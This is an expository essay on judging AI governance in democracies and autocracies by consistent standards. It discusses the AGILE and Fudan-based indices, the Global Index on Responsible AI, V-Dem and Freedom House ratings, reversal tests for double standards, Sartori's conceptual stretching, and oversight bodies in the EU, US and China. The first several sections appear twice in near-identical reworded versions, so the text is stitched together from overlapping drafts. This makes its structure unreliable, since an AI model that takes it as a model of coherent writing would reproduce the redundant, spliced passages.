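# Comparing AI governance in democracies and authoritarian states by the same standards

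## What is being compared, and what would count as a double standard

AI governance is the laws, institutions and practices that direct and limit how a society makes and uses artificial intelligence, including how the state itself uses it. Researchers, governments and advocacy groups compare countries' AI governance, sometimes to learn which rules work and sometimes to praise or shame. The most disputed comparisons are between countries with different political systems, especially the United States and China. Critics tend to complain either that the analyst judged one side more harshly than the other or that the analyst treated unlike things as alike.

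Four recent rankings give an idea of how far apart the results can be. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and partner institutes, scores 40 countries. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, produced for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance by a team based mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, scores 40 economies. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and starts from human rights. The fourth, an early pilot by four researchers, scores 27 countries on how well their political and economic conditions protect them against an AI-assisted slide into authoritarian rule.

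| Ranking | Countries | Where China and the US stand | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | China first, US second | AI development, low exposure to AI risk, policy instruments, and results such as public trust and open research |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | 40 | US first (77.5 points), China second (71.4) | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, in equal parts |
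| Adeleke and colleagues | 135 | US 27th, China 42nd | AI policies and government initiatives, civil-society involvement, background conditions such as the rule of law |
| Pilot on AI and democratic backsliding | 27 | China last (28.6 points; Denmark leads with 86.2) | Conditions that make democratic erosion less likely |

These indices measure different things, so their disagreement is not evidence of bias. One country could deserve its different rank on each. The Fudan-based team counts the supply of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and help with digital infrastructure for poorer countries, and it ranks China first in the world on inclusiveness. Adeleke and colleagues count whether governance measures exist and what they contain, and they state that they do not assess whether the measures work. The pilot measures exposure to a political danger, and a country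 can have many AI regulations and still be badly exposed.

Chinese public money funded the work of Zeng and colleagues, and the president of Fudan University said that the central and Shanghai governments back the other centre, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Simple home bias would put China first in both indexes, but the Fudan-based team put the United States six points ahead. The funding is still a good reason to check the indicators closely. Any bias would have to appear within an index, as a fact that earned points for one country and would not have earned them for another.

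### Regime type, and who assigns it

Regime type is the class a country falls into by how it chooses and constrains its rulers. The classes run from closed autocracy to liberal democracy, and the most widely used version comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from thousands of country experts. It has four classes:

- A closed autocracy has no multiparty election for the executive, and basic democratic components such as freedom of expression and association are absent.
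- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for the executive, but those freedoms, or the fairness of the vote, fall short.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association.
- A liberal democracy meets all of that and also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law.

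China is a closed autocracy, one of 35 in the world at the end of 2025. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, ending a run of more than 50 years in the top class. The plus sign on the US entry means that the margin of error reaches into the class above, so the country could still be a liberal democracy on the report's own data.

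The underlying score is more informative than the label. On the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a plausible range of 0.51 to 0.62, and it now ranks 51st of 179 countries. The drop is about three times the next largest that year, according to V-Dem's steering committee, and only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 record a bigger one. The committee also cautions that indicators about the conduct of elections still describe the 2024 vote, which limited how far the separate index of electoral democracy could fall (it went from 0.84 to 0.74). The committee endorses V-Dem's main indices, but not the four-class typology that researchers have built from them.

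Freedom House, an American non-profit, also rates countries. It gives each one 0 to 4 points on 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100, and applies the same method whatever a country's location, ethnic or religious composition, or wealth. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points and the status "Free", and China 9 points and the status "Not Free". The American score fell 3 points in the year and 12 over two decades. Both organisations record a decline in the United States, but the decline moved the country into a lower class only on V-Dem's scale.

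Raters classify some other countries differently. Nord and colleagues classify India and Hungary as electoral autocracies, while Freedom House rates both Partly Free, at 62 and 65 points. According to Pew Research Center, a third rater, the Economist Intelligence Unit, also scores political participation and political culture, so its rating covers somewhat more. An analyst who writes "democracies do X and autocracies do Y" has therefore already chosen a classification, and that choice determines whether a handful of large countries count as democracies or autocracies. The analyst should at least name the rater and the year, and for the United States in 2026 it is better to give the score as well.

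Regime type also predicts less about AI governance than the labels "democratic" and "authoritarian" suggest. In the ranking by Adeleke and colleagues, China (42nd) places above South Africa (77th) and Panama (87th), which V-Dem lists as electoral democracies, and below the electoral autocracies Hungary (29th) and Singapore (40th). Democracies do hold the great majority of the top places, but part of that pattern is built in because the index includes two V-Dem measures among its background conditions. Using the ranking to show that democracies govern AI better would therefore be partly circular.

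### Double standards and false equivalence

A double standard is counting the same kind of fact differently for two countries without a reason that would apply to both. In two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, the police match faces from railway-station cameras against a national photo database, with no warrant and no notice to passengers. An analyst files Arden's system under "repression" and Belmar's under "crime prevention". If the only reason for the different labels is that Arden is a rival and Belmar an ally, the analyst has applied a double standard.

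An analyst makes the opposite error, false equivalence, by treating two practices as alike because they share a feature, while ignoring a difference that matters to the judgement. In a changed version of the example, Belmar's police need a judge's order for every search and publish the number of searches each year, and passengers they wrongly detain can sue. Arden's police need nobody's permission, and its courts refuse such complaints. An analyst could truthfully write that "both governments run facial recognition on their own citizens", but giving both countries the same mark would be a false equivalence.

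Guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely. An analyst accused of singling out China will be inclined to conclude that all states do the same, and one accused of whitewashing will look for differences and find them, since any two countries differ in many ways.

The reversal test is a simple check for double standards. The analyst writes down the facts and the verdict, swaps the names of the two countries without changing any facts, and considers whether the verdict still seems right. If it doesn't, either the names influenced the verdict or there is an unstated reason for the difference. In the second case, the analyst has to state the reason as a general rule and apply it to every country in the comparison, including those where it is inconvenient.

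Zeng and colleagues' explanation for why China and the United States traded places is a good case for testing whether both are held to the same standard. They attribute the American fall mainly to a trend toward more lenient AI legislation. Washington had repealed Executive Order 14110, its general order on safe and trustworthy AI, and was still drafting a replacement. The test is whether China would have lost the same points for repealing a comparable instrument. If the scoring rule gives a lower score to any country without such an instrument in force, the American score passes.

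It is harder to judge whether the other half of their explanation, that China has "more consistent and stable AI governance policies", applies a double standard. The same words would fit a democracy that left its rules alone. But governments that can lose elections reverse their predecessors' policies more often, so a criterion that rewards stability as such will tend to favour states where power does not change hands. I would not call this a double standard, since the criterion is the same for everyone, but it needs an argument that stability makes AI governance better and not just easier to score.

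## What is being compared, and what would count as a double standard

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and practices by which a society directs and limits the making and use of artificial intelligence, including the state's own use. Researchers, governments and advocacy groups compare countries' AI governance, sometimes to learn which rules work and sometimes to praise or shame. The most disputed comparisons are between countries with different political systems, above all the United States and China. Critics of these comparisons tend to complain either that the analyst judged one side more harshly or that the analyst treated unlike things as alike.

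Four recent rankings illustrate how far apart the results can be. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and partner institutes, scores 40 countries. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, produced by a team based mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, scores 40 economies. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and starts from human rights. The fourth, an early pilot by four researchers, scores 27 countries on how well their political and economic conditions protect them against an AI-assisted slide into authoritarian rule.

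| Ranking | Countries | Where China and the US stand | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | China first, US second | AI development, low exposure to AI risk, policy instruments, and results such as public trust and open research |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | 40 | US first (77.5 points), China second (71.4) | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, in equal parts |
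| Adeleke and colleagues | 135 | US 27th, China 42nd | AI policies and government initiatives, civil-society involvement, background conditions such as the rule of law |
| Pilot on AI and democratic backsliding | 27 | China last (28.6 points; Denmark leads with 86.2) | Conditions that make democratic erosion less likely |

These indices measure different things, so their disagreement alone does not prove bias. One country's different rankings could all be correct. The Fudan-based team, for instance, counts the supply of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and help with digital infrastructure for poorer countries, and China ranks first of the 40 on its inclusiveness dimension. Adeleke and colleagues count whether governance measures exist and what they contain, and say they do not assess whether the measures work. The pilot measures exposure to a political danger,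 and a country can have many AI regulations and still be badly exposed.

Chinese public money funded the work of Zeng and colleagues, and the president of Fudan University has said that the central and Shanghai governments back the other centre, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Simple home bias does not explain both rankings, because the Fudan-based team put the United States six points ahead of China. The funding is still a good reason to check the indicators closely. Any bias would have to appear within an index, as a fact that earned points for one country but would not have earned them for another.

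### Regime type, and who assigns it

Regime type is the class a country falls into by how it chooses and constrains its rulers. A common version comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from more than 4,000 scholars and other country experts. It has four classes:

- A closed autocracy has no multiparty election for the executive, and basic components of democracy such as freedom of expression and association are absent.
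- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for the executive, but those freedoms, or the fairness of the vote, fall short.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association.
- A liberal democracy meets all of that and also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law.

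China is a closed autocracy, one of 35 at the end of 2025. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy after more than 50 years in the top class. They mark the new rating with a plus sign because its margin of error reaches into the class above, so the country could still be a liberal democracy. They also note that V-Dem's steering committee endorses the project's main indices but not this four-way typology.

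The underlying score is more informative than the label. On the 0-to-1 Liberal Democracy Index, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a plausible range of 0.51 to 0.62, and it now ranks 51st of 179 countries. The drop is about three times the next largest that year, according to V-Dem's steering committee, and only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 show a bigger one. The separate index of electoral democracy fell from 0.84 to 0.74, but it had limited room to fall because its indicators on the conduct of elections still reflect the 2024 vote.

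Freedom House, an American non-profit, also rates countries, giving each one 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. It applies the same method to every country, regardless of location, ethnic or religious composition, or wealth. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points and the status "Free", and China 9 points and the status "Not Free". The American score fell 3 points in the year and 12 over two decades. Both organisations record a decline in the United States, but V-Dem moved it to a lower category, while Freedom House still rates it "Free".

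Raters classify some other countries differently. Nord and colleagues classify India and Hungary as electoral autocracies, while Freedom House rates both Partly Free, at 62 and 65 points. According to Pew Research Center, a third rater, the Economist Intelligence Unit, also scores political participation and political culture, so its ratings cover somewhat more. An analyst who writes "democracies do X and autocracies do Y" has therefore already chosen a classification, and for a few large countries that choice determines which group they belong to. The analyst should at least name the rater and the year, and for the United States in 2026 it is better to give the score as well.

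Regime type also predicts less about AI governance than the labels "democratic" and "authoritarian" suggest. In the ranking by Adeleke and colleagues, the top 28 countries are all on V-Dem's list of democracies, but below them the regime types are mixed. The electoral autocracies Hungary (29th) and Singapore (40th) rank above China, which ranks above the electoral democracies South Africa (77th) and Panama (87th). Using the index to show that democracies govern AI better is also slightly circular, because two V-Dem measures among its background conditions together make up about 4% of the score.

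### Double standards and false equivalence

A double standard means treating the same kind of fact differently for two countries without a reason that would apply to both. In two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, the police check faces from railway-station cameras against a national photo database, with no warrant and no notice to passengers. An analyst files Arden's system under "repression" and Belmar's under "crime prevention". If the labels differ only because Arden is a rival and Belmar an ally, the analyst has applied a double standard.

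False equivalence is the opposite error of treating two practices as alike because they share a feature, while ignoring a difference that matters to the judgement. In a changed version of the example, Belmar's police need a judge's order for every search and publish the number of searches each year, and a passenger whom they wrongly detain can sue. Arden's police still need nobody's permission, and its courts refuse such complaints. It would be true that both governments run facial recognition on their own citizens, but giving both countries the same mark on that basis would be a false equivalence.

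Guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely. An analyst accused of singling out China will be inclined to conclude that "all states do this", while one suspected of whitewashing will look for differences and find some, since any two countries differ in many ways.

An easy check for double standards is the reversal test. The analyst writes down the facts and the verdict, swaps only the names of the two countries, and sees whether the verdict still seems right. If it doesn't, either the names influenced the verdict or there is an unstated reason for the difference. If there is such a reason, the analyst has to state it as a general rule and apply it to every country in the comparison, including the ones where it is inconvenient.

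Swapping the countries' names is a way to test Zeng and colleagues' explanation for why China and the United States have traded places since their previous edition. They attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient trend in AI legislation, because Washington repealed Executive Order 14110, its general order on safe and trustworthy AI, and had only begun to draft a replacement. The verdict passes the test if China would have lost the same points for repealing a comparable instrument, as it would if the scoring rule gives a lower score to any country without such an instrument in force.

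The other half of their explanation, that China has "more consistent and stable AI governance policies", is harder to defend. The phrase would apply equally to a democracy that left its rules alone. But a government that can lose an election is more likely to see its successor undo its policies, so a criterion that rewards stability as such will tend to favour states where power does not change hands. That isn't a double standard, since the criterion is the same for everyone, but using it requires an argument that stability makes AI governance better.

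Unequal treatment can also be fair. The 27-country pilot includes general measures of democratic health so that an authoritarian state scores worse than a democracy with the same level of AI capability. The stated reason is that authoritarian regimes are more prone to concentrate power, so a tool that is tolerable under strong checks becomes dangerous without them. That reason applies to any country, so the leeway given to a country has to change when its checks do. Nord and colleagues report that their measure of legislative constraints on the American executive lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest point in over 100 years. Someone who used to give American agencies the benefit of the doubt because Congress was watching them now has to give them less of it, or the fair distinction becomes a double standard.

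The reversal test cannot detect false equivalence, because a verdict of "both the same" stays the same when the names are swapped. A better test for that is whether the analyst would object if Belmar abolished its judge's order. If so, the order matters, and the analyst cannot ignore it when comparing Belmar with Arden.

The test also covers only the facts the analyst has. Adeleke and colleagues cut a country's score by 4% if they find one documented case of its government deploying an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to rights, and by up to 10% for four or more. The same rule applies to all 135 countries, so it passes the swap. But it depends on published cases or credible reports, and the team acknowledges that these may be harder to find where civil society is weak or the state restricts information. Belmar could lose points for a system that its newspapers or lawsuits brought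 to light, while Arden lost none for the same system because nobody there was free to write about it.

### "You do it too"

Suppose an official in Belmar criticises Arden's camera network, and a spokesman for Arden replies that Belmar's own agencies buy phone-location records from data brokers. This kind of reply is traditionally called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". If it is true, it is evidence about the official's consistency, and perhaps the official's motives, but not about whether Arden's police use the cameras to find peaceful critics, or whether a person they wrongly identify can get the error corrected.

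The reply cannot improve Arden's record, but it should not be dismissed. The purchase of location records is a second practice, and an analyst can ask the same questions about it as about the cameras. The reply may also show that the official has not thought through a criterion. If the objection to Arden was that the state tracks people's movements without a warrant, Belmar's purchases seem open to the same objection. The official then has to condemn both practices or find a relevant difference and state it as a rule.

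Criticism of who produces a ranking should also be kept separate from criticism of its scores. The fact that Freedom House is American does not show that its score of 9 for China is wrong, and a critic who thinks it is wrong has to identify the indicators it got wrong and cite the facts. Freedom House also took 3 points off the United States in one year, a loss that only Bulgaria matched among the countries rated Free. Similarly, the Chinese state's funding of the AGILE ranking is a reason to examine it more closely, but does not show that its scores are wrong.

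Settling any of these disputes takes evidence about what governments and companies actually do. That evidence comes from legal texts, composite indices, expert ratings, public surveys, inventories of surveillance systems, records of AI harm, and detailed studies of individual systems.

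## Theory: when concepts mean the same thing in different political systems

Comparing the number of "AI regulators" in China and France is not very useful if the term refers to a party office in one country and a court-like authority in the other. Political scientists have debated this problem for more than fifty years, mostly about parties and elections, and their tools need few changes to work for AI governance.

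### Stretching a concept, or climbing the ladder

In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Giovanni Sartori (1970) noted that there were about 80 states in 1946 and expected 150 before long, but the vocabulary for describing them came from Western political experience. Scholars who wanted to cover the new states tended to keep the old words and use them more loosely. He called this conceptual stretching, which means widening a concept to cover more cases until it no longer has a definite meaning.

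Sartori's remedy relies on the distinction in logic between a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, and its intension, the set of properties a thing must have for the word to apply. If an analyst drops a required property, more cases usually qualify. Sartori pictured this as a ladder of abstraction. "Civil service" is fairly low on it, because the term presupposes a modern state. "Administration" is higher, and "staff", in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, fits almost any political arrangement. An analyst who moves up from "civil service" to "staff" knows which properties have been dropped, so the broader term is less specific but still precise.

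Conceptual stretching applies a concept to more cases without openly giving up any part of its definition. To detect it, Sartori asks analysts to state what the concept excludes. Theorists who explained politics through "groups" never said what a non-group would be, so no observation could count against their theory.

He worried most about words that people in democracies use carefully about their own countries but loosely about others. In Western debates, "participation" meant citizens acting of their own accord. "Mobilisation", a military word that entered politics largely through fascism and Nazism, meant authorities setting people in motion. Comparative scholars had begun to use the two almost interchangeably. Writing that a totalitarian state has "participation" suggests that something like democratic participation happens there, which may be true but needs evidence beyond the shared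 word. "Public consultation" on AI rules raises the same problem today. Regulators in Beijing and Brussels both publish drafts and invite comments, but people can openly organise a campaign against the draft only in Brussels.

Sartori also objected to treating every difference as a matter of degree. Two countries can have more or less of something only if both have it, so researchers first have to establish whether each one does. If he is right, a 0-to-100 score for "independent oversight" is meaningless for a country that has none. Other political scientists think that democracy, at least, comes in degrees, and V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index is built on that view. An index team can accommodate both positions by publishing its yes-or-no judgement separately from the score.

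In *Comparing and Miscomparing* (1991), Sartori called categories that lump together non-comparable cases "cat-dogs" and blamed them for the failure of comparative politics to find general laws. "Digital authoritarianism" would become a cat-dog if it covered a censorship ministry, an advertising network and a faulty welfare algorithm.

### Different institutions, same job

Different institutions are functionally equivalent when they do the same job in different countries. Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune argued in *The Logic of Comparative Social Inquiry* (1970) that whether things can be compared depends on how general the analyst's language is, not on the things themselves. They answered the complaint that apples and oranges can't be compared by pointing out that both are fruit.

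Janda (1971), in *Conceptual Equivalence and Multiple Indicators in the Cross-National Analysis of Political Parties*, needed a definition of "party" for a dataset covering every region of the world. The available definitions were either too narrow or too loose. One required a party to nominate candidates for elected office, which excluded many organisations that area experts called parties. Another included almost anything that called itself a party. Janda defined a party as an organisation that "pursues the goal of placing its avowed representatives in government positions", whether by winning elections, appointing people directly or subverting the system.

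Under that definition, a sole ruling party and an opposition party are both parties. Janda moved electoral competition from the definition to the list of ways parties can differ, so the study still covers it. A team comparing AI regulators can do the same with independence, provided that it then measures how independent each regulator is.

Sartori accepted that different institutions can sometimes do the same job, but thought scholars had taken this idea much too far. He noted that elections can serve many purposes, including making a despot look legitimate, but that free elections everywhere let voters choose and dismiss office holders. If the job of a party system is "communication" between citizens and the authorities, every country has a substitute for one. If its job is to let citizens press their demands all the way through to policy, he saw no substitute. So whether two institutions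 are equivalent depends heavily on how precisely the analyst describes the job, and an analyst who describes it vaguely enough can find an equivalent anywhere.

In *Equivalence in Cross-National Research* (1966), Przeworski and Teune proposed a way to measure the same concept in countries where it takes different forms. They combined questions that are identical in every country with questions specific to each, and used the identical ones to check the specific ones. For example, to measure people's ability to challenge an automated decision about a welfare benefit, the identical questions could be whether the agency tells people that software was involved and whether they can get an official to look again. The specific questions might cover complaints to the data protection authority in France, lawsuits in the United States, and petitions to the "letters and visits" offices in China. A question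 about petitions is worth including if, within China, the localities where petitions succeed are also the ones where people can get an official to look again. *A note on measuring political participation in comparative research* applied the method to a large set of indicators and supported the claim that it works better than identical questions alone.

The method needs many observations within each country. Surveys provide them, but a country may have only four bodies that oversee AI, so for institutions the analyst usually has to argue for equivalence in words, which takes local knowledge. Janda used no country-specific indicators because, he said, he did not know other cultures well enough.

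### Adjectives, and the steps from a concept to a score

In the 1980s and 1990s, dozens of countries held elections but remained quite different from established democracies such as Sweden, and scholars described them by adding adjectives to the word "democracy". In *Democracy with Adjectives* (1997), David Collier and Steven Levitsky found hundreds of such labels and showed that they differ in kind. Some, such as "parliamentary democracy", describe a full democracy with an additional property. Others, such as "illiberal democracy", describe a country that lacks something a full democracy has, and Collier and Levitsky called these diminished subtypes. A diminished subtype has the advantage of describing a case in more detail without claiming that it is a full democracy.

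They also described scholars adding a requirement to the definition. After some elected governments in Latin America proved unable to control their armies, several writers began to require that elected officials have effective power to govern. Such a change can improve the definition, because the new case has exposed something the old one took for granted. It can also be a way of excluding a disliked country from a flattering category, and the safeguard is to apply the new requirement to every country already in that category.

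Robert Adcock and David Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2001), separated four levels at which a comparison can go wrong:

- The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a term.
- The systematised concept is the one meaning that a particular analyst adopts and defines.
- Indicators are the questions or measures the analyst uses to detect it.
- Scores are the results for each case, which may be numbers or categories.

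A measurement is valid when the scores capture the systematised concept. Adcock and Collier allow indicators to differ between countries, as long as they all measure the same systematised concept. The levels also help locate disagreements. If a Chinese official and a European one mean different things by "oversight", better indicators will not resolve their disagreement, because it is about the background concept, two levels above the indicators.

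### Working through "independent oversight of AI"

At the background level, "independent oversight" can mean a regulator, an auditor, a court, a free press or an ethics board, and "independent" can mean free from companies, from ministers or from a ruling party. One workable systematised concept has three requirements:

1. The body can obtain information about an AI system whether or not the operator agrees.
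2. It can make the operator change or stop the system, alone or by going to court.
3. Neither the operator nor anyone the operator answers to can tell the body what to find, or punish it for a finding by dismissing its members or cutting its funds.

These requirements do not name any type of institution, so several bodies could meet them together. But a company's advisory ethics board fails the second requirement, and a police force's own compliance unit fails the third.

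The third requirement defines independence relative to a particular operator. A regulator can be independent of one operator but entirely dependent on another, so the analyst has to specify whose AI system is under review.

| | Bodies that might oversee a company's AI | Bodies that might oversee police AI | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member state | Data protection authority, authorities under the AI Act, courts | Data protection authority, courts | Governments giving the job to agencies they direct |
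| United States | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, courts | Courts, legislatures and their auditors, inspectors general | Dismissal of members by the president |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China, other ministries, courts | Higher police and party bodies, prosecutors | The Communist Party directs all of these bodies |

The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but Italy gave much of the work to its digital and cybersecurity agencies, which answer to the government. Such an agency could oversee a private hospital's diagnostic software well but do a poor job of overseeing software run by a ministry.

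The United States has no single AI regulator, so several institutions share the job. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can investigate and publish but cannot order an agency to stop anything, so it meets the second requirement only together with Congress or a court. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies) and three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance. That left the board with too few members to act. These dismissals count heavily against the United States on the third requirement, though federal judges, whom the president cannot dismiss, still meet it.

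China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also an office of the Communist Party's central leadership. It still oversees companies in the case of a video app's recommendation algorithm, because it can demand information and order changes, and the company has no say over the agency's staff. An analyst who says that Party control rules out oversight would have to say the same of every Western agency that takes instructions from a minister.

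The equivalence fails in two situations. The first is when the operator answers to the same leadership as the regulator, as the police do. In China, the party's political and legal commissions supervise the police, the prosecutors and the courts, so none of these bodies can uphold a finding that the leadership opposes. The second is when a private company runs the system but the leadership has a stake in what the system does. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a regulator that examines how a chatbot answers questions about party leaders is enforcing the leadership's interest instead of limiting it.

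The analyst can describe the Chinese arrangement accurately in two ways. One is to move up the ladder of abstraction by dropping the third requirement, independence, and comparing "external review of AI", which all three places have. The other is to use a diminished subtype such as "party-led oversight" and state that it lacks independence. Calling the arrangement "independent oversight" because the regulator is a separate office from the police would be conceptual stretching.

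Even with a good definition, weak indicators can distort the scores. Asking whether a country has designated an AI regulator gives China a yes and the United States a no, which favours centralisation, although centralisation is not part of the concept. Asking whether a law guarantees the regulator's independence does not show whether its officials are dismissed. Cases in which a body stopped a government's own system and the government complied are more informative. In February 2020, for example, a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people as likely welfare cheats, and the government did not appeal. Such cases are rare, though, and their absence proves little in a country where nobody has yet brought a challenge.

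### Comparing regimes or comparing practices

The discussion so far has assumed that analysts compare countries or their institutions. A second school thinks analysts should instead compare practices, wherever they occur.

The case for comparing regimes is that a tool's consequences depend on who can stop its misuse. If the opposition may win the next election, the people who control a face-matching system may soon be out of power and under investigation. Regime type summarizes much of this information, including whether courts rule against the executive and whether journalists can report what they find. It also gives some indication of what a government might do with a system it has not yet abused.

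Marlies Glasius, in *What Authoritarianism Is … and Is Not* (2018), argued that research on authoritarian regimes pays too much attention to elections, lacks a proper definition of authoritarianism and looks almost only at nation states. She defined authoritarian practices as patterns of action by which those in control sabotage their accountability to the people under them, through secrecy, disinformation or the silencing of critics, and illiberal practices as organised infringements of people's autonomy and dignity. The two often occur together, but authoritarian practices mainly harm democracy, while illiberal practices mainly harm human rights.

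Her approach has clear advantages for studying AI. It covers companies, police departments and cross-border intelligence partnerships, which have no regime type but can hide what a system does from the people it affects. It can also identify a practice years before any rater changes a country's label, and it avoids arguments over how to classify countries such as India and Hungary. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, use it to compare six AI systems across countries, and call the systems equivalent only on a "specific and limited basis".

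In *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance*, a policy brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Sabhanaz Rashid Diya (2024) treats authoritarianism as a set of values also found in liberal societies. Her main American example is COMPAS, software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An investigation found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones. She concludes that Western AI systems can erode trust as much as those built under autocracy.

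Sartori's test of exclusion is useful here. If racially skewed error rates are enough to make a system authoritarian, it is hard to say which harmful systems are not, and the word ends up meaning "bad". Glasius's distinction fits the case better. The unequal errors are an injustice, and arguably an illiberal practice. The company's secrecy about its method bears on accountability, as does the Wisconsin supreme court's 2016 decision to let a judge use the score anyway, with written warnings attached. The COMPAS charge against American courts is therefore much narrower than the one in the brief, and better supported.

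Diya's brief also shows that regime labels are hard to apply consistently. It describes India and Brazil as two of the world's most populous democracies, then a few paragraphs later lists both among "authoritarian and hybrid regimes".

The main objection to comparing practices is that it leaves out the institutions that can stop a practice. An analyst who records only the cameras would give Arden and Belmar the same score. Diya's own evidence is some of the best support for this objection. She argues that the EU's AI Act depends on the courts and rights law around it, and that the same text could become a tool of control in a country without them. The Act's ban on manipulative AI could let a government outlaw a chatbot that embarrassed it. In India, the government told companies to seek permission before releasing "unreliable" models after Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about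 whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. She also cites research by the think tank Justitia, which found that 13 countries had used Germany's 2017 law on removing illegal posts as a template for censorship.

The objection is valid against comparisons of tools. It mostly fails against Glasius, because her definition includes sabotage of accountability. To establish sabotage, a researcher has to find out who could have demanded an answer and what happened when they did. In the SyRI case, a full description of the practice includes the lawsuit, the judgment and the government's retreat.

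The objection is still partly right, because a description of a practice covers only what has happened so far, and an institution may matter most in a crisis that has not come yet. But relying too heavily on this point can mislead, as a British case shows. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful. The force revised its policies and resumed using the technology, and other forces have since expanded their use of it. The ruling changed the conditions for using the technology but did not end its use, so an analyst who had inferred from "liberal democracy" that the courts would stop the police from using it would have been wrong.

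On balance, the practice is a better unit than the regime for judging AI systems, as long as each case file records who could have stopped the practice and whether anyone tried. Analysts can then use regime type to explain differences between cases. If they instead use it to decide how bad each practice is, they will find that autocracies behave worse partly because they built that assumption into the method.

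### Whose standards?

Some critics reject the comparison entirely, arguing that its criteria are Western. In its serious form, the objection is that independence from the ruling party matters only if the party's interests can diverge from the people's, and official Chinese doctrine denies that they do. Chinese officials also put the rights to subsistence and development first, and by that ordering a government that uses AI to cut crime and deliver services quickly may be governing well. Western governments have weakened their own case. Diya describes wealthier countries buying up early supplies of Covid-19 vaccines while preaching solidarity, and European states denouncing Chinese technology while planning to buy it.

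Sartori conceded that the vocabulary of politics is largely Western but denied that scholars should therefore give it up. A category that doesn't fit one society may still fit another. A government's account of local values may also differ from what people there think. Diya cites a survey by a Beijing newspaper's think tank in which nearly 80% of Chinese respondents opposed automatic facial recognition in Beijing's commercial areas and 96% worried about privacy.

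The more common answer is to judge states by standards they have accepted. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, including China and Russia, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It says AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and it calls for oversight, impact assessment and audit. An analyst can therefore hold China to that text without imposing a foreign value. The United States was outside UNESCO at the time, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026, so the text binds it even more loosely than it binds China. A better common standard for the two is the UN General Assembly's resolution of March 2024, which the United States drafted and the Assembly adopted without a vote. It calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law.

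These texts are not legally binding, and their key terms are open to dispute. The Recommendation does not define "mass surveillance", so any government can say its own programme is targeted. Governments also sign the same text while meaning different things by it. Diya describes how China and Russia have used terms like "information security" in UN proposals broadly enough to include control over what people say. An analyst who relies on a shared text therefore has to decide what its terms mean, which reopens the original dispute over values on a smaller scale.

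Shared international texts are least helpful for defining independence. The UNESCO Recommendation calls for oversight but would not settle whether a party office can provide it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees an "independent and impartial tribunal", and the United States has ratified it, but China signed it in 1998 and has not ratified it. Anyone who wants to hold China to that standard needs an argument that does not depend on China's signature.

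In 2014 China set up courts in Beijing and Shanghai to hear cross-district cases, because local governments were pressuring local judges. For much the same reason, the party sends inspection teams from the centre to investigate provincial officials. China's state constitution protects courts from interference by administrative bodies, social organisations and individuals. The leadership thus accepts that an official should not control the body that checks him, but makes an exception for itself. A critic can ask why it makes that exception without appealing to any Western value.

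## Laws and policy documents: comparing rules on paper and rules in force

Comparative lawyers use the functional method, which starts from a problem that every country has instead of from the name of a statute. For example, police in Paris, Detroit and Shanghai can all search a photo database for a face caught on camera. A researcher who instead looks up the "AI act" for each city will find a long regulation for Paris and no general AI statute for the other two, and may wrongly conclude that only the French police face any rules.

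In *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, Michaels (2006) writes that users of the method care more about the effects of rules than about legal categories, so they often compare how courts respond to similar events. Like political scientists, they also compare institutions that serve equivalent functions. Some call the law that best serves its function the better law, but Michaels considers the method weak for evaluating laws and strong for understanding, comparing and criticising them.

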